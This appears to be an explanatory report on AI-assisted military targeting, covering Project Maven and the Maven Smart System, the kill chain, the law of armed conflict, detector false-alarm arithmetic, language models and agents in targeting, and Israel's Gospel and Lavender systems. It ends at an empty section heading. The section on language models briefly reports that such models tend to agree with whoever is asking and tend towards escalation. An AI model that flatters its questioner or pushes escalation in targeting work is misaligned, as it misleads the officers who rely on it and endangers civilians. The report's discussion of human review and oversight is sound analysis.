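# AI-Assisted Targeting and Battlefield Management: Project Maven, Its Safety Principles and Their Enforcement

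## What AI targeting systems are and which law applies to them

An AI targeting system is software that helps an armed force find things it might attack and decide which to attack first. It takes in drone video, satellite images, radar returns and intelligence reports, marks objects that may be targets, and moves each one through the steps that lead to a strike. The best-known example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in April 2017 to apply machine learning to military intelligence and later extended to targeting. Most users now use it through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data-analysis company Palantir that shows detections and other military data on one map and lets people work on targets there.

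Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). That is about 340 targets a day, and somebody had to identify each one and decide whether the law allowed an attack on it.

### The kill chain, followed through one target

Military planners call the sequence from finding a possible target to striking it the kill chain. Armies divide it into different steps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, describes soldiers practising the kill chain in roughly six steps: they identify possible targets, locate them, filter out the unlawful ones, prioritise the rest, assign each to a firing unit, and fire.

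In an invented example, an army is under rocket fire, and one of the launchers is a truck parked in an orchard at the edge of a village. *Identifying* the truck starts when detection software draws a box around it in a drone's image and labels it a probable launcher. An analyst then looks at the image and either agrees or decides that it shows a farm lorry with irrigation pipes on the back. *Locating* the truck means working out coordinates precise enough for a weapon and checking that it is still there, because launchers tend to drive off soon after they fire.

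The law applies most obviously to *filtering*, when somebody has to establish whether the truck belongs to the enemy, who lives in the farmhouse 60 metres away, and whether there is a clinic nearby on the planners' no-strike list. If the truck passes, it joins fourteen other lawful candidates that morning, and somebody has to *prioritise* them. The truck ranks near the top if it is about to fire again and further down if it has run out of rockets. *Assigning* it means choosing between, for example, an artillery battery that can shoot at once and an aircraft that is ten minutes away but carries a smaller bomb. That choice can greatly affect the risk to the people in the farmhouse. Finally, an authorised officer approves the strike and a crew *fires*. Analysts then study new images to judge what the strike hit, which many descriptions of the kill chain count as a further step.

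Without the software, Probasco writes, people do most of this by hand and have many chances to make errors as they collect data, seek permission and match munitions to targets. With it, the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Commanders understandably want to save that many staff, but a smaller cell also has fewer people who might notice a mistake. If the analyst wrongly accepts the label on the farm lorry, every later step can work perfectly and the strike will still hit a farmer.

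### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system informs or recommends a military decision that a person then makes. An autonomous weapon system, once activated by a person, can select and engage targets without further human action. A drone that circles over an area, detects the signal of an enemy radar and dives on it without a person's approval is an autonomous weapon. Software that puts a box around a truck in an image is decision support, and Probasco puts the Maven Smart System in that category. Palantir in effect does too, since it says, according to Reuters' *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

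The distinction is clear in principle but harder to maintain when software proposes the target, the weapon and the timing together. Suppose an officer's screen shows one truck, already labelled a launcher and matched with the nearest battery, with an estimate that the truck will leave within four minutes. The officer formally makes the decision, but most of what went into it came from the software. The officer can still refuse, but that means finding a reason, perhaps requesting another drone pass, and probably losing the target, while approving takes one click.

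Something close to this already exists. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) includes an account of a public demonstration in which Stanley turned an object on the map into a detection with a "left click, right click, left click", moved it into a workflow, compared options for attacking it and passed the chosen one on for action. Stanley's point was that one system now covers the whole path, where officers used to watch eight or nine. A former senior defence official saw a "big deal" in the same development. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), the official contrasted a platform that comes up with targets and hands them to people for review with one that forces use to do the targeting itself. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to link sensors, weapons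 and commanders across all its services.)

When software only recommends targets, an officer who must approve each strike can stop one, and investigators have a person to question if it goes wrong. Neither is true once an autonomous weapon is in the air, unless its makers have built in a way to call it back. Still, whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon is a poor guide to how much thought a person gave to a strike beforehand. The category also affects which rules apply. Governments have aimed much of their policy, such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, at autonomous weapons. Software that only recommends targets can fall partly or wholly outside such rules.

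### The law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law, which governs how parties to a war may fight, applies whichever category a system falls into, though it has no rules specific to AI. Its most detailed written rules on attacks are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have never ratified the protocol, but its core rules also bind them as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as obligatory. Governments disagree more about the details of these rules than about the rules themselves.

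Distinction is the most basic of these rules. Attackers may target only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A working rocket launcher easily qualifies, but a farm lorry does not unless the enemy is using it to carry rockets, which an image from above may not show. A detection model measures how closely a shape resembles the launchers in its training images. A high confidence score therefore doesn't establish who is using the object or for what, and finding that out often requires other intelligence.

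Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack that the attacker expects to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The commander makes this judgement beforehand, on the information reasonably available, so the outcome doesn't by itself prove whether the attack was lawful. The law provides no formula for weighing military advantage against civilian harm. Software can estimate the blast radius and perhaps how many people are in the farmhouse. But the military advantage of destroying the launcher depends on what it would do in the next hour and on the commander's wider plan, and two conscientious commanders could disagree about it.

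The law also requires precautions in attack. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and give effective warning when circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty continues after the officer approves the strike. If a school bus then pulls up beside the orchard, the people running the attack must stop it if they can, so a system that passes strikes on quickly also needs a quick way to call them off.

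"Feasible" means practicable at the time, taking military and humanitarian considerations into account. Better software could therefore raise the standard, since an army that can call up six recent images of a target in seconds has less excuse for relying on a single image. It could also reduce checking in practice if commanders use the time saved to strike more targets.

Weapons review takes place before a system is used in combat. Article 36 of the Protocol requires its parties to determine whether the law would prohibit the use of any new weapon, means or method of warfare that they study, develop, acquire or adopt. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. Lawyers disagree about whether a decision-support system needs such a review. A shared map does not resemble a weapon, but software that nominates targets and recommends munitions shapes how an army uses force, and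 there is a fair argument that this makes it part of a method of warfare. Review is also difficult because the software changes quickly. Probasco describes a 90-day development cycle for the Maven Smart System, with companies and algorithms added and removed along the way, so the product in use in June may differ noticeably from the one reviewed in January.

These duties bind states, organised armed groups and the people who fight for them. The Protocol places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which in the orchard case means the officer who approved the strike and probably the staff who prepared it. A soldier who carries out a plainly unlawful order can also be guilty of a crime, as can a superior who knew of crimes, or should have known, and did nothing to prevent or punish them. Software has no legal duties, and the International Committee of the Red Cross,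 which promotes and helps to develop this body of law, insists that responsibility cannot pass to an algorithm. That principle is sound, but an officer who reasonably trusts a wrong detection may have committed no crime, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it. The officer's state may still be responsible for the strike.

### Project Maven from 2017 to 2026

Maven began as an intelligence analysis project, not a targeting system. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded it on 26 April 2017 with a short memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Work wrote that the department had taken only tentative steps with AI and needed to move much faster. He wanted the new team to turn the department's enormous volume of data into usable intelligence at speed, starting by automating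 part of the analysis of drone video for the campaign against ISIS. The algorithms would detect and classify objects and alert analysts to them, but the memo doesn't mention choosing what to strike. Work wanted results in 90-day sprints and monthly progress reports. The under secretary for intelligence would oversee the team, and its steering group would include the department's lawyers.

US special forces first used the algorithms in 2017 in East Africa, against al-Shabaab, an Islamist group based in Somalia. By December, intelligence analysts were using them for drone missions against ISIS in Iraq and Syria. Google, an early contractor, chose not to renew its contract after staff protests in 2018.

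The move towards targeting began inside the programme. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran it, wanted AI to connect intelligence with operations, and the artillery of the 18th Airborne Corps was willing to work with him. The corps and at least 21 companies built up the Maven Smart System through the Scarlet Dragon exercises, each of which began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Probasco reports friction over the move into targeting, partly because the intelligence community had other plans for the money. By February 2024 US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, was using Maven to narrow down targets for more than 85 airstrikes in Iraq and Syria.

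In 2022 the Pentagon began dividing responsibility for Maven between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, and its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The intelligence under secretary kept some duties. The transfer took longer than planned. Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, quotes the AI office's deputy head, who blamed a stopgap budget that kept funding level and left no money for the move.

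In 2023 the agency's share, NGA Maven, became a program of record, which means it has its own continuing place in the defence budget. The agency told Defense Daily that this took nine months of work on requirements and approvals. The Maven Smart System did not gain the same status then. Probasco found in 2024 that the Scarlet Dragon version still had no guaranteed long-term funding and got some of its money from the AI office. People who say Maven "became a program of record" may therefore mean the 2023 event or another three years later.

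Palantir's contracts grew regardless. In May 2024 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a five-year contract worth up to $480 million, with a first order of $153 million, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*. A year later the Pentagon added $795 million, raising the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through May 2029, according to Defense Daily's *Amid Soaring Demand, Palantir Gets $795 Million Boost For Maven Smart System* (2025). The Pentagon need not spend the full amount, but the ceiling may also prove too low, since the budget request for fiscal 2027 alone included more than $1.5 billion to widen access to the system, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026).

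Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that by March 2026 every US combatant command, the major headquarters that run operations, was using the platform. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, a rise he linked to the Iran war. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that from 1 October the Marine Corps let authorised personnel at every level of its covered commands have accounts. Not all account holders use the platform regularly, however. In 2024 Central Command had about 13,000 Maven accounts, but only about 2,500 of their holders logged in at least a few times a week. The platform also handles logistics and troop records, so not all of its users choose targets.

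On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System itself become a program of record by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. His memo also required oversight to move from the geospatial agency to the AI office within 30 days and gave future contracting to the Army. The new status would bring a dedicated budget line and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. The change matters for safety as well as for Palantir's revenue. Feinberg expected it to ensure rigorous testing and "create clear lines of accountability", and Probasco told DefenseScoop that the services had no formal training for the system because it lacked that status.

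It is unconfirmed whether the change took effect on time. Feinberg had let officials adjust the timetable if a step threatened to disrupt delivery to the forces. In early August a Pentagon official said the department was still evaluating "programmatic options". Earlier in the year, its leaders had suggested folding the platform into a new, larger command-and-control programme instead. On 22 September, eight days before the deadline, Harper said Feinberg had ordered the transition but did not say it had happened.

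Two months later, less information was public. The AI office had become the Super Intelligence Office under a presidential order on terminology, and it had removed most of its leadership from its website. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, still refers only to a directive to make the platform a program of record. An anonymous source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury, whose appointment as director of the Maven Smart System had become public in August, no longer held the post, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who did.

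## How the Maven Smart System turns sensor data into targets

The Maven Smart System takes a possible target through a fairly settled series of steps. Its parts come from different places, though people tend to call all of it "Maven". According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in June 2026, the platform draws on many data feeds, only some of which come from Maven's own target-recognition models. For several years the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced those models while Palantir built the platform around them. So if a box on an officer's screen is around the wrong truck, the mistake may come from a recognition model even though Palantir's software is working correctly.

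### From labelled images to detections

An object detector learns from images in which people have drawn a box around each object of interest and named it, for example "towed artillery". During training, the model predicts where the boxes belong and what they contain, and the training software adjusts it to reduce the difference between its predictions and the human labels. After many rounds, the model can draw boxes on images that nobody has labelled and give each a score for how closely the object resembles its category. Maven's team had 150,000 labelled images by December 2017, and the collection later grew to at least 4 million. In November 2025 the geospatial agency awarded another labelling contract, worth up to $708 million over seven years.

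The labels limit what a detector can do. The 18th Airborne Corps concentrated on 12 kinds of object in its early work with Maven, according to the Field Artillery Association's *White Papers*, a set of short notes by the corps' artillery staff. A model with 12 categories can only assign an object to one of them or leave it unmarked. If its training images include no lorries carrying irrigation pipes, it can't learn to tell them from launchers, which look similar from above. Someone also has to set the score above which a detection appears on screen. A lower threshold shows more of the real launchers but also more lorries mistaken for them.

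How well a detector works also depends on the type of image. Drone video shows it the same vehicle in many frames, so a mistake in one frame may disappear in the next. A satellite photograph covers far more ground in less detail. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres, a ten-metre truck is only about 33 pixels long. Synthetic-aperture radar builds a picture from the echoes of radio pulses. It works at night and through cloud, but a truck shows up as a cluster of bright spots, so a model trained on photographs needs separate training to recognise it.

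Armies accept these limits because they collect far more images than people can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

Maven's tool for searching satellite images is called Broad Area Surveillance – Targeting (BAS-T). Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer at the corps, describes how it works in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. After a satellite passes over, the models process its photographs or radar images and mark objects such as missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. Analysts then accept or reject the detections, which is the first time a person looks at a possible target. Developers also use the analysts' answers to improve the next version of the model. If a tired analyst accepts a detection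 that is actually a farm lorry, the mistake can go into the next round of training as a correct answer.

### One map for many sources

A detection by itself is a box with a name, a score, a place and a time. An analyst also wants to know whether anyone has picked up radio signals from the same spot, which enemy unit operates nearby and what the building next door is. This information used to be in separate systems with incompatible formats, and CSIS describes analysts working from printouts from terminals in different locations. Drew Cukor, Maven's first chief, said that people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

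The platform deals with this through an ontology, a common data model that defines the kinds of thing that matter (a vehicle, a unit, a building), the properties each can have and how they can relate to one another. Engineers write rules that convert every feed into those terms. Suppose a satellite image shows a launcher at 09:10, and a radio sensor picks up a launcher's signal at 09:25 from somewhere inside an oval 300 metres long. Once both reports are records of a vehicle with a position, a time and a margin of error, software can test whether they describe the same vehicle. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly.

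Matching records this way can also create errors that no single sensor made. If the launcher drove off at 09:20 and transmitted from the next field, while a farm lorry pulled into its old place, the software may merge the two reports. The map will then show a launcher where the lorry is, apparently confirmed by both reports. People wrote the matching rules long beforehand, and an officer who sees only the merged result may have little reason to check the separate reports behind it.

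The map outlines potential targets in yellow and marks friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not strike in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's 2024 reporting. A blue outline appears only if somebody has entered the site, so if a clinic moves and nobody updates the list, the map won't mark its new location. Two users may also see different information about the same place because, as Probasco notes, the platform can restrict data by role and security clearance. This makes the map easier to share with allies, but a liaison officer might not see an intercept that would show what is there.

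### From a detection to a fire mission

The whole staff sees new detections at the same time. In the 18th Airborne Corps, Chabrier-Montijo writes, the field artillery intelligence officer and the imagery analysts then vet and validate them against three documents the commander already approved. The high-payoff target list ranks the kinds of target that matter most to the plan. The target selection standards set how accurate and recent the information must be before anyone acts on it, and the attack guidance matrix covers how and when to attack each kind of target. The commander therefore makes many of the judgements about launchers in general, before anyone has seen the truck in the orchard.

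Detections that pass go to the Target Workbench, where operators approve or reject targets and put them in order. Staff must finish the legal filtering by this point, and the software can do only part of it.

For an approved target, another tool, which Pentagon AI chief Cameron Stanley calls the AI Asset Tasking Recommender, recommends aircraft and munitions. CSIS reports that in the Pentagon's public demonstrations, users compared the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps' work on Maven, told C4ISRNET (2021) that a future war would come down to "the best shooter for the target or the least worst-case shooter". The platform also holds information about civilians in the area, but expected civilian harm is not among the three criteria CSIS mentions. If the recommender leaves it out, the top-ranked option may simply be the quickest, and the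 officer has to consider civilian harm separately.

The platform sends the officer's choice as a message in a format that older systems can read. An artillery target goes to the Army's fire-control software, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, which turns it into a fire mission. For an aircraft, the platform publishes the target as a "track", a standard digital record that an air operations centre receives over military data links. *138th Field Artillery Brigade Incorporates Artificial Intelligence* (Lyddane, 2024) describes one such arrangement, in which five soldiers at an air base in Qatar worked beside a Maven field representative and passed digital information to their brigade's fire-control staff in Jordan. Operations staff validated what the algorithms had found before any of it became a fire mission.

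More recent versions need fewer people in this process. According to Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, which draws on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026, parts of the software can run so automatically that a person approves the target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet. With that set-up, approval may be the only human step between the detection and the order to fire. After the strike, users watch the effects through the same sensors and store their damage assessments on the platform.

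### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that does well in tests can still produce mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe Maven's own models. Suppose a region has 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are rocket launchers, and a detector flags 90% of the launchers and 2% of the other 9,900 vehicles. It flags 90 launchers and 198 other vehicles, so only 31% of the vehicles it flags are launchers.

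A vendor could fairly advertise this detector as 98% accurate, since it classifies 9,792 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, although a detector that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common launchers are in the area being searched. In a military convoy of 100 vehicles with 50 launchers, the same model would produce 45 correct boxes and about one false alarm.

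Officers already think in roughly these terms when they decide where to trust the software. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, recounts an argument she has heard about a war at sea. If civilian ships have had time to leave an area, forces could treat whatever remains as hostile, and a model that detects only "something there" might be good enough. The arithmetic works, but only if the civilian ships have actually left, and the argument fails in a city, where forces can't assume that civilians are gone.

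A second source of evidence can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a radio sensor also picks up 90% of launchers and wrongly responds to 2% of other vehicles, and its errors are independent of the detector's. If the staff act only when both agree, they find 81 of the 100 launchers, and false alarms fall from 198 to about four, so 95% of the alarms are real. But they miss 19 launchers instead of 10. Each independent positive result multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a launcher by 45 (90% divided by 2%). The odds start at 1 to 99, rise to about 1 to 2 after the image and reach about 20 to 1 after the radio signal. A commander under rocket fire might prefer to act when either source reports a launcher, which would catch 99 launchers but produce nearly 400 false alarms.

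Most of the benefit disappears if the two sources tend to make the same mistakes. The enemy might put out decoys that look and transmit like launchers. Suppose 20 of the detector's 198 false alarms are such decoys, and the radio sensor responds to every one. About 24 false alarms then pass both checks, and the share of confirmed launchers that are real drops from 95% to 77%. If half of the original false alarms fool both sensors, fewer than half of the confirmed launchers are real.

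| What counts as an alarm | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image detector alone | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Both sources agree, with independent errors | 81 | 4 | 95% |
| Both agree, but 20 false alarms fool both | 81 | 24 | 77% |
| Both agree, but 99 false alarms fool both | 81 | 101 | 45% |
| Either source, with independent errors | 99 | 392 | 20% |

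The 18th Airborne Corps used this kind of cross-checking. Its *White Papers* report that combining electronic intelligence with image detections let the intelligence officer distinguish real equipment from decoys more accurately and confidently, but they give no figures. It is harder to know whether two sources are independent. Two image detectors may have learned from the same labelled pictures. A database entry that seems to confirm a detection may have come from an earlier pass by the same model. An analyst who sees the word "launcher" before looking at the picture isn't a fully independent check either.

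### What the published accuracy figures measure

Few accuracy figures for Maven's detectors are public, and they don't all measure the same thing. The earliest dates from December 2017, when the team deployed a model to the Middle East to analyze video from ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week after combat trials began, the model could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, reports worse results from the early drone work in Somalia. Special operators there found the software useless at first and disconnected it. It later proved some help, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of the software's detections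 were wrong.

The same model could have produced both figures if the 80% is the share of real objects it found and the Somalia figure is the share of its alarms that were mistaken. The imaginary detector above, for example, finds 90% of launchers, but 69% of its alarms are false. Anyone quoting an accuracy rate for a targeting system needs to know which of the two it measures, because missed launchers endanger the army's own side, while false alarms endanger people in lorries mistaken for launchers.

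In the best-known comparison, made public in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects in tests about 60% of the time, while human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84%, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. The training images came disproportionately from deserts, and the software's success rate dropped in other terrain. The article gives no false-alarm rate for either. The analysts were imperfect too, getting about one object in six wrong. If they look only at what the software has marked, the team can find at most about 60% of the objects, however good the analysts are. But the software can search areas that no analyst would have reached.

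When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Manson says, the detectors weren't adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. US staff collected more satellite images and pressed companies such as Microsoft and Amazon to retrain the detectors overnight, using images of the long column of tanks on its way to Kyiv. The detectors then started to find Russian equipment, though Manson gives no accuracy rate from before or after the retraining. This suggests that developers can fix such a gap within days if they have fresh images of the right things, but also that the detectors may be at their worst in the first days of a war in an unfamiliar place.

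Changing weather also reduced performance during the corps' exercises. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed the decline and worked with developers to correct it, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. This safeguard is sensible, but it works only if someone notices the decline. An operator will probably notice if a model suddenly marks every haystack as a target, but if it starts missing a third of the launchers, nothing on the screen will show the error.

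No more recent accuracy rate is public, but CSIS writes that the platform's performance has by all accounts improved dramatically since 2024. Vision models have become much better in that time, so 60% is probably too low for today's detectors on familiar terrain. Their accuracy in forest, snow or a crowded city remains unknown outside the government. Manson reports that when developers adapted Maven's algorithms to run on drones and trained them on Chinese ships, the algorithms could sometimes recognise a destroyer.

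### What language models add

Language models came to Maven later than the detectors. They run through a Palantir layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform, which initially used Anthropic's Claude. CSIS lists several tools from Palantir's unpublished documentation. Maven Threads lets users question and analyse documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that have access to an organisation's own information and tools, and Maven Logic lets people build functions on top of a language model without writing code. Another feature helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies, a slow job that has little to do with choosing targets.

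Pentagon users of these tools went through 20 billion tokens a day during the 38-day air campaign against Iran, according to Breaking Defense (2026). A token is a word or part of one, so this is roughly 15 billion words, including both what the models read and what they wrote. Palantir has also demonstrated agents, which are language models that carry out several steps in a row and call on other software. In one example from March 2026, an agent took in detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. ExecutiveGov reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had launched Agent Network, a capability for AI-enabled battle management.

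Manson says that language models speed up the work around the detections so that people can decide quickly, but don't find the targets in images themselves. An anonymous official at the geospatial agency told her that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. That is one insider's estimate, but the division of labour it implies is plausible. Still, finding targets and helping with them are harder to separate than this suggests. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the agency, told Manson that a language model can absorb thousands of detections and identify patterns in them over time. If it reduces 4,000 detections to a paragraph about the ten that matter, it strongly influences which ones people look at.

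A language model's mistakes are also harder to catch than a detector's. An analyst can compare a detector's box with the picture underneath, and testers can run the detector on images with known contents and count the misses and false alarms. A language model's error usually reads as well as a correct sentence. For example, a model might summarize an informant's report that "launchers may have used the orchard in March" as "launchers use the orchard". The summary drops the doubt and the date, and an officer who already has a yellow box on the screen now seems to have a second source. To find the mistake, someone has to read the original report, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

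A language model's answer also depends on how the question is worded. Manson notes that language models tend to agree with the questioner, and that several studies have found they tend towards escalation. An officer who asks "What supports treating this truck as a launcher?" may get a list of reasons, while one who asks "What else could this truck be?" might be told that it could be irrigation equipment. A detector has no comparable weakness, because it gives the same image the same score whoever is using it.

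Agents add a further difficulty because an early mistake carries through to later steps. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes the task correctly about 82% of the time. Manson mentions one safeguard, having the AI check its answer before giving it. This can catch occasional slips, but a model that misread the informant's report once may well misread it the same way again, just as one decoy can fool two sensors. Linking every claim to the original document, and giving a person time to read it, would be a more independent check.

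### Development by live exercise

In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in late 2020, soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps and a team of Marines ran an algorithm over commercial satellite images to find an inflatable tank standing in the open at the corps' base in North Carolina. They sent its position to a Marine missile unit, which hit the tank. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, said in August 2024 that this "digital target pass" had taken 743 minutes and now took less than one, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

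People often repeat these numbers as the time it takes to strike a target, but they seem to cover less than that. MeriTalk (2024) quotes Cogbill's description of the original exercise, which was to take in data, use AI to identify potential targets and pass them digitally to a shooter. It is unclear when the clock started and stopped. The target was also an inflatable tank on the army's own land, so nobody had to settle the questions about farmhouses and clinics that take time in a war. The gain is still real, since much of the 743 minutes presumably went on moving data between incompatible systems, a delay that made nobody safer. But under a minute is the time for a digital handover, and an officer who used it as the limit for the whole decision would have almost no time left for checking.

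The slower part is getting approval to strike. In January 2023, during the exercise Scarlet Dragon Oasis, the corps and Central Command showed that they could complete the Sensitive Target Approval and Review process within two hours, Chabrier-Montijo writes. US forces use that process to get senior approval for strikes that carry unusual risks, such as heavy civilian harm. In the same exercise, the algorithms found training equipment in North Carolina and Nevada. The corps sent targets to an artillery unit in Nevada, which fired live rounds, and, through an air operations centre, to a B-52, which dropped live bombs in North Carolina.

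The engineers worked at the pace of the exercises. Companies placed staff beside the soldiers to teach them the software and collect complaints. For some tasks the programme hired two or more companies to try different approaches, and a separate contractor, MORSE Corporation, ran continuous testing. Probasco writes that General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps and later Central Command, judged progress more by how efficient targeting became than by whether the developers had met technical milestones. This let the developers change direction, and it also made efficiency their goal. Another regular exercise floods analysts with thousands of detections, and the Army Research Laboratory and the geospatial agency use the results to improve later models.

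Exercises are a good place to measure accuracy because the organisers, unlike anyone in a war, know where every dummy tank is and can count the ones the software missed. Yet the corps' most widely quoted results are about speed and staffing. Exercises also test only what the organisers include, so a model can get very good at finding American training equipment on American ranges without anyone learning how well it works on a busy village road.

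The *White Papers* report that in a computer-simulated exercise in October 2020, the intelligence officer and the software produced targets faster than the fire support staff could handle them, and the corps had to slow the process down. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that Cogbill gave the Maven Smart System a "C". The Scarlet Dragon series has continued and runs three times a year, according to the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself. In Scarlet Dragon 26-1, an artillery brigade practised unloading a rocket launcher from a transport aircraft while receiving target data through the Maven Smart System.

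The claim that about 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 cell of more than 2,000 comes from Probasco's study. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, watched a development exercise in June 2023 and received data from the platform. They used records to support some findings, such as the count of 21 companies, which they confirmed from contract data (some interviewees put the number as high as 70). The published study gives no such support for the staffing comparison, which it states in two sentences with round numbers and no reference. It also does not define "performance", which could mean targets per hour, time per target or something else. Probasco says the details of the system's use were not appropriate to publish.

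Later accounts have made the claim sound firmer. Army Times wrote that the 20 soldiers managed the same workload, and CSIS calls the comparison the most striking public measure of the platform's productivity. But the 2003 cell worked through a real invasion against an enemy who moved, hid and fired back, while the corps was running exercises. Labellers, satellite analysts at other agencies and company engineers also contribute to what the small cell sees, and it is unclear from the study who counts towards the 20 or whether the 2,000 includes their equivalents. The hundredfold saving is best read as an informed estimate by people close to the programme, though even a tenfold saving would mean 200 people doing the work of 2,000.

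## Comparable systems in Israel, Ukraine, NATO and China

Most of the published results for Maven come from exercises or from officials who are pleased with it. By contrast, Israeli soldiers have described, mostly anonymously, how they used similar software in a long war. The Israeli army says much of what they describe is false.

### The Gospel and Lavender

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes objects and places to attack. The Washington Post, which in 2024 interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Israel's systems, describes it as software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms. It uses intercepted communications, satellite images and social media data to produce the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other possible targets. One algorithm searched satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets. A former officer said such tools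 did a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank", the army's list of places it is ready to strike.

The Gospel also recommended private homes where suspected militants lived as targets, according to *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 +972 Magazine investigation based on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. A system that selects buildings can therefore, in practice, target the people who live in them.

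Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, while an AI system produced 100 a day during the May 2021 war. By its own count, the army attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023. That is about 430 a day, compared with at most about 120 in the 2014 war and about 340 for US forces in Iran. The army said its Gospel system had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, but that help could have been anything from finding a tunnel to confirming an address.

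+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which relies on accounts from six anonymous intelligence officers, reports that the Lavender system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be an active militant. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target.

Human Rights Watch (2024) links Lavender to positive-unlabelled learning. This method learns from confirmed militants and treats everyone else as unknown, whereas an ordinary classifier would also learn from confirmed civilians. It looks for features that are more common among the known militants, then scores the unknown people by how closely they match. The method suits an army that knows some members of Hamas but has no list of people it has cleared. It also makes false alarms hard to count, because an unknown person with a high score may be an undiscovered militant or a civilian who resembles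 one.

The model's features reportedly included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones often and moving house often. These may have helped identify militants in peacetime, but by late 2023 the war had displaced about 1.7 million people in Gaza, and many had lost or swapped their phones, so the same features could describe many civilians. It is not known whether the army retrained the model to allow for this. One source who worked with the data science team told +972 Magazine that the training data also included civil defence workers. A model trained on such data would tend to treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls as a sign of militancy.

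A third tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the phones of marked people and alerted officers when one of those people entered a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army has a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details.

### What intelligence officers said about its use

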